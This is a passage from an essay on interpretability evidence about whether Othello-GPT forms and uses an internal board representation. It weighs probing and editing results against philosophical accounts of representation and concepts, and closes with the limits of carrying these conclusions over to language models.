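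The network also does not always need the whole board to find legal moves. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. By then most squares are full and the empty ones are increasingly likely to be legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. Edits still worked in this half of the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without them, so the network probably uses both the board and a simpler rule.

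### The board or the next legal move

A square's state might stand for the disc on that square, or only for something about which moves are legal next. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested which of these a network relies on when it learns a new task. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few examples, and checked how it labeled other games, repeating this with many sets of labels. If the network relies on the board, two lists of moves that lead to the same board should get the same label, and lists that lead to different boards should often get different ones. The Othello networks instead tended to group boards by their legal next moves.

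This is what we should expect of the last layer. Each move in the training games was picked at random from the legal moves, so two boards with the same legal moves have the same ideal prediction. With 60 tokens, the unembedding can use at most 59 of the final activation's 512 dimensions to set the probabilities. A linear probe still decodes 99.5% of squares at this layer, but to predict this move, the network no longer needs any information that distinguishes boards with the same legal moves.

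On Millikan's theory, the middle-layer state stands for whose disc is on a square, while the last-layer state stands for which moves can come next. The consumers of the middle-layer square states include later neurons that respond to patterns that make a particular move legal, such as an empty square next to a line of "yours" that ends in "mine". A disc on E6 can help make many different moves legal, depending on the rest of the board, so the disc being "mine" or "yours", rather than any single move's legality, explains why responding to its state was useful in training.

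The board is abstract. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out that the rules of Othello are essentially a grammar that allows some moves and forbids others, so tracking them is weak evidence that a network can model physical processes. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) adds that a convention links each token to a square. If we reflected the board and relabelled its squares to match, every rule would still hold, so the rules alone don't determine which corner is A1.

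The network's internal state is in error if it has the value for "mine" when the disc is the opponent's. Researchers deliberately produced such states by editing the network, which then chose moves that would have been legal if the state had been right. This shows that a wrong state can cause a wrong move. To show that a wrong state caused an illegal move the network made without edits, researchers would have to apply Harding's corrective test to that move.

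Temporary errors seem to occur within a single prediction. One neuron in the second layer pushes B4, C4 and D4 toward "yours" if the opponent has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. Sometimes B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers then have to correct the result.

### Local rules and free recombination

That neuron's rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. Millière and Buckner describe evidence that the network has a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of separate and sometimes conflicting rules whose combined result is usually right. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes an automated search for such neurons. The network's architecture may partly explain why it has these rules. A person can update the board after each move, but Nanda and colleagues note that to do this a transformer would need about as many layers as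 there are moves, and this one has eight.

Local rules can still produce a consistent board, so consistency has to be tested separately. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show that legal next moves are weak evidence of consistency. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, and any column with space is legal. A model that picks columns at random is right for over 99% of boards. They therefore test longer continuations. The model should allow the same continuations after two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and at least one different continuation after lists that lead to different boards.

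According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the Othello network trained on random games passed these tests and the one trained on championship games didn't. The criticism that the world model is inconsistent therefore applies mainly to the championship network, while the best probing and editing results come from the random-game network. The championship network had far fewer games to learn from. It may also have failed partly because experts avoid bad moves, so a network that predicts expert play well gives some legal moves very low probabilities.

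Evans's generality constraint requires more than consistency, because "mine" would have to apply to any square in any arrangement of the others. The edits on unreachable boards are good evidence of recombination among squares, since the network handled arrangements that could never have appeared in training. But each edit changed only one square, and the probes have a separate "mine" direction for each square. Sixty-four separate states could therefore explain these results without a general concept of "mine". A better test would be to predict one square's "mine" direction from its "yours" direction and the directions for the other 63 squares, then check whether adding it to the network's activations has the right effect.

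The network also makes very little use of these states. It predicts moves, and Millière and Buckner find no evidence that it simulates future moves to plan a game. When it had to learn new tasks, it relied on which moves were legal. Shea's account requires a concept to serve general-purpose thinking, so on that account the network has no concept of a disc or a board.

### The verdicts

These verdicts concern the network trained on random games.

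| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain information about the board | Probes classify up to 99.6% of squares correctly | Yes |
| The format is linear | 99.6% for "mine" and "yours", 75% for black and white | Yes, for the relative labels |
| The network uses the information | After an edit, nearly all predicted moves are legal on the altered board | Yes, though probably not for every endgame move |
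| The state stands for the disc on a square and can be wrong | Later neurons depend on whose disc it is, and false states cause matching errors | Probably, in the middle layers |
| The network has the concept | Squares recombine, but "mine" may be 64 separate states that serve one task | Not established, and no on Shea's account |

The network does better by Dennett's standard. Suppose eight of the 60 moves are legal on a typical turn. Someone who knows that the network plays legal moves needs about 3 bits to specify each move, instead of 5.9. Over 10,000 moves this saves about 29,000 bits, far more than it takes to state the rules of Othello. Describing the network as playing legal moves also works for openings missing from the training data. The shortest version of that description mentions the board, so the board is a real pattern in the network's behaviour, even if many local rules produce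 it. The same standard doesn't settle whether the network has a general concept of "mine", because a separate state for each of the 64 squares would produce the same moves.

Andrew Ng drew a much larger conclusion in 2023, as *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) recounts. He wrote that the Othello work supports the view that language models build world models, and he connected this with understanding. The paper accepts that the evidence goes beyond a correlation that only a researcher can access, but denies that calling something a world model is enough to show understanding.

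The way of testing is mainly what carries over to language models. A linear probe for truth or plural number may also fail because the researcher chose the wrong label. Othello-GPT also shows that next-token training can lead a network to form and use an internal state that tracks something the tokens never display.

The Othello-GPT evidence doesn't support equally strong conclusions about language models. A list of Othello moves determines the whole board, whereas a text leaves most of the world it describes unspecified. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that a network recovers the structure of its domain only as far as its training data require. Researchers could generate 20 million Othello games that covered the rules evenly, but text covers some subjects densely and others hardly at all. Researchers can also edit the board state inside Othello-GPT and check the moves it then predicts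 against a complete list of legal ones. No such list exists for what a language model should say after someone edits its internal state for "Paris is in France".
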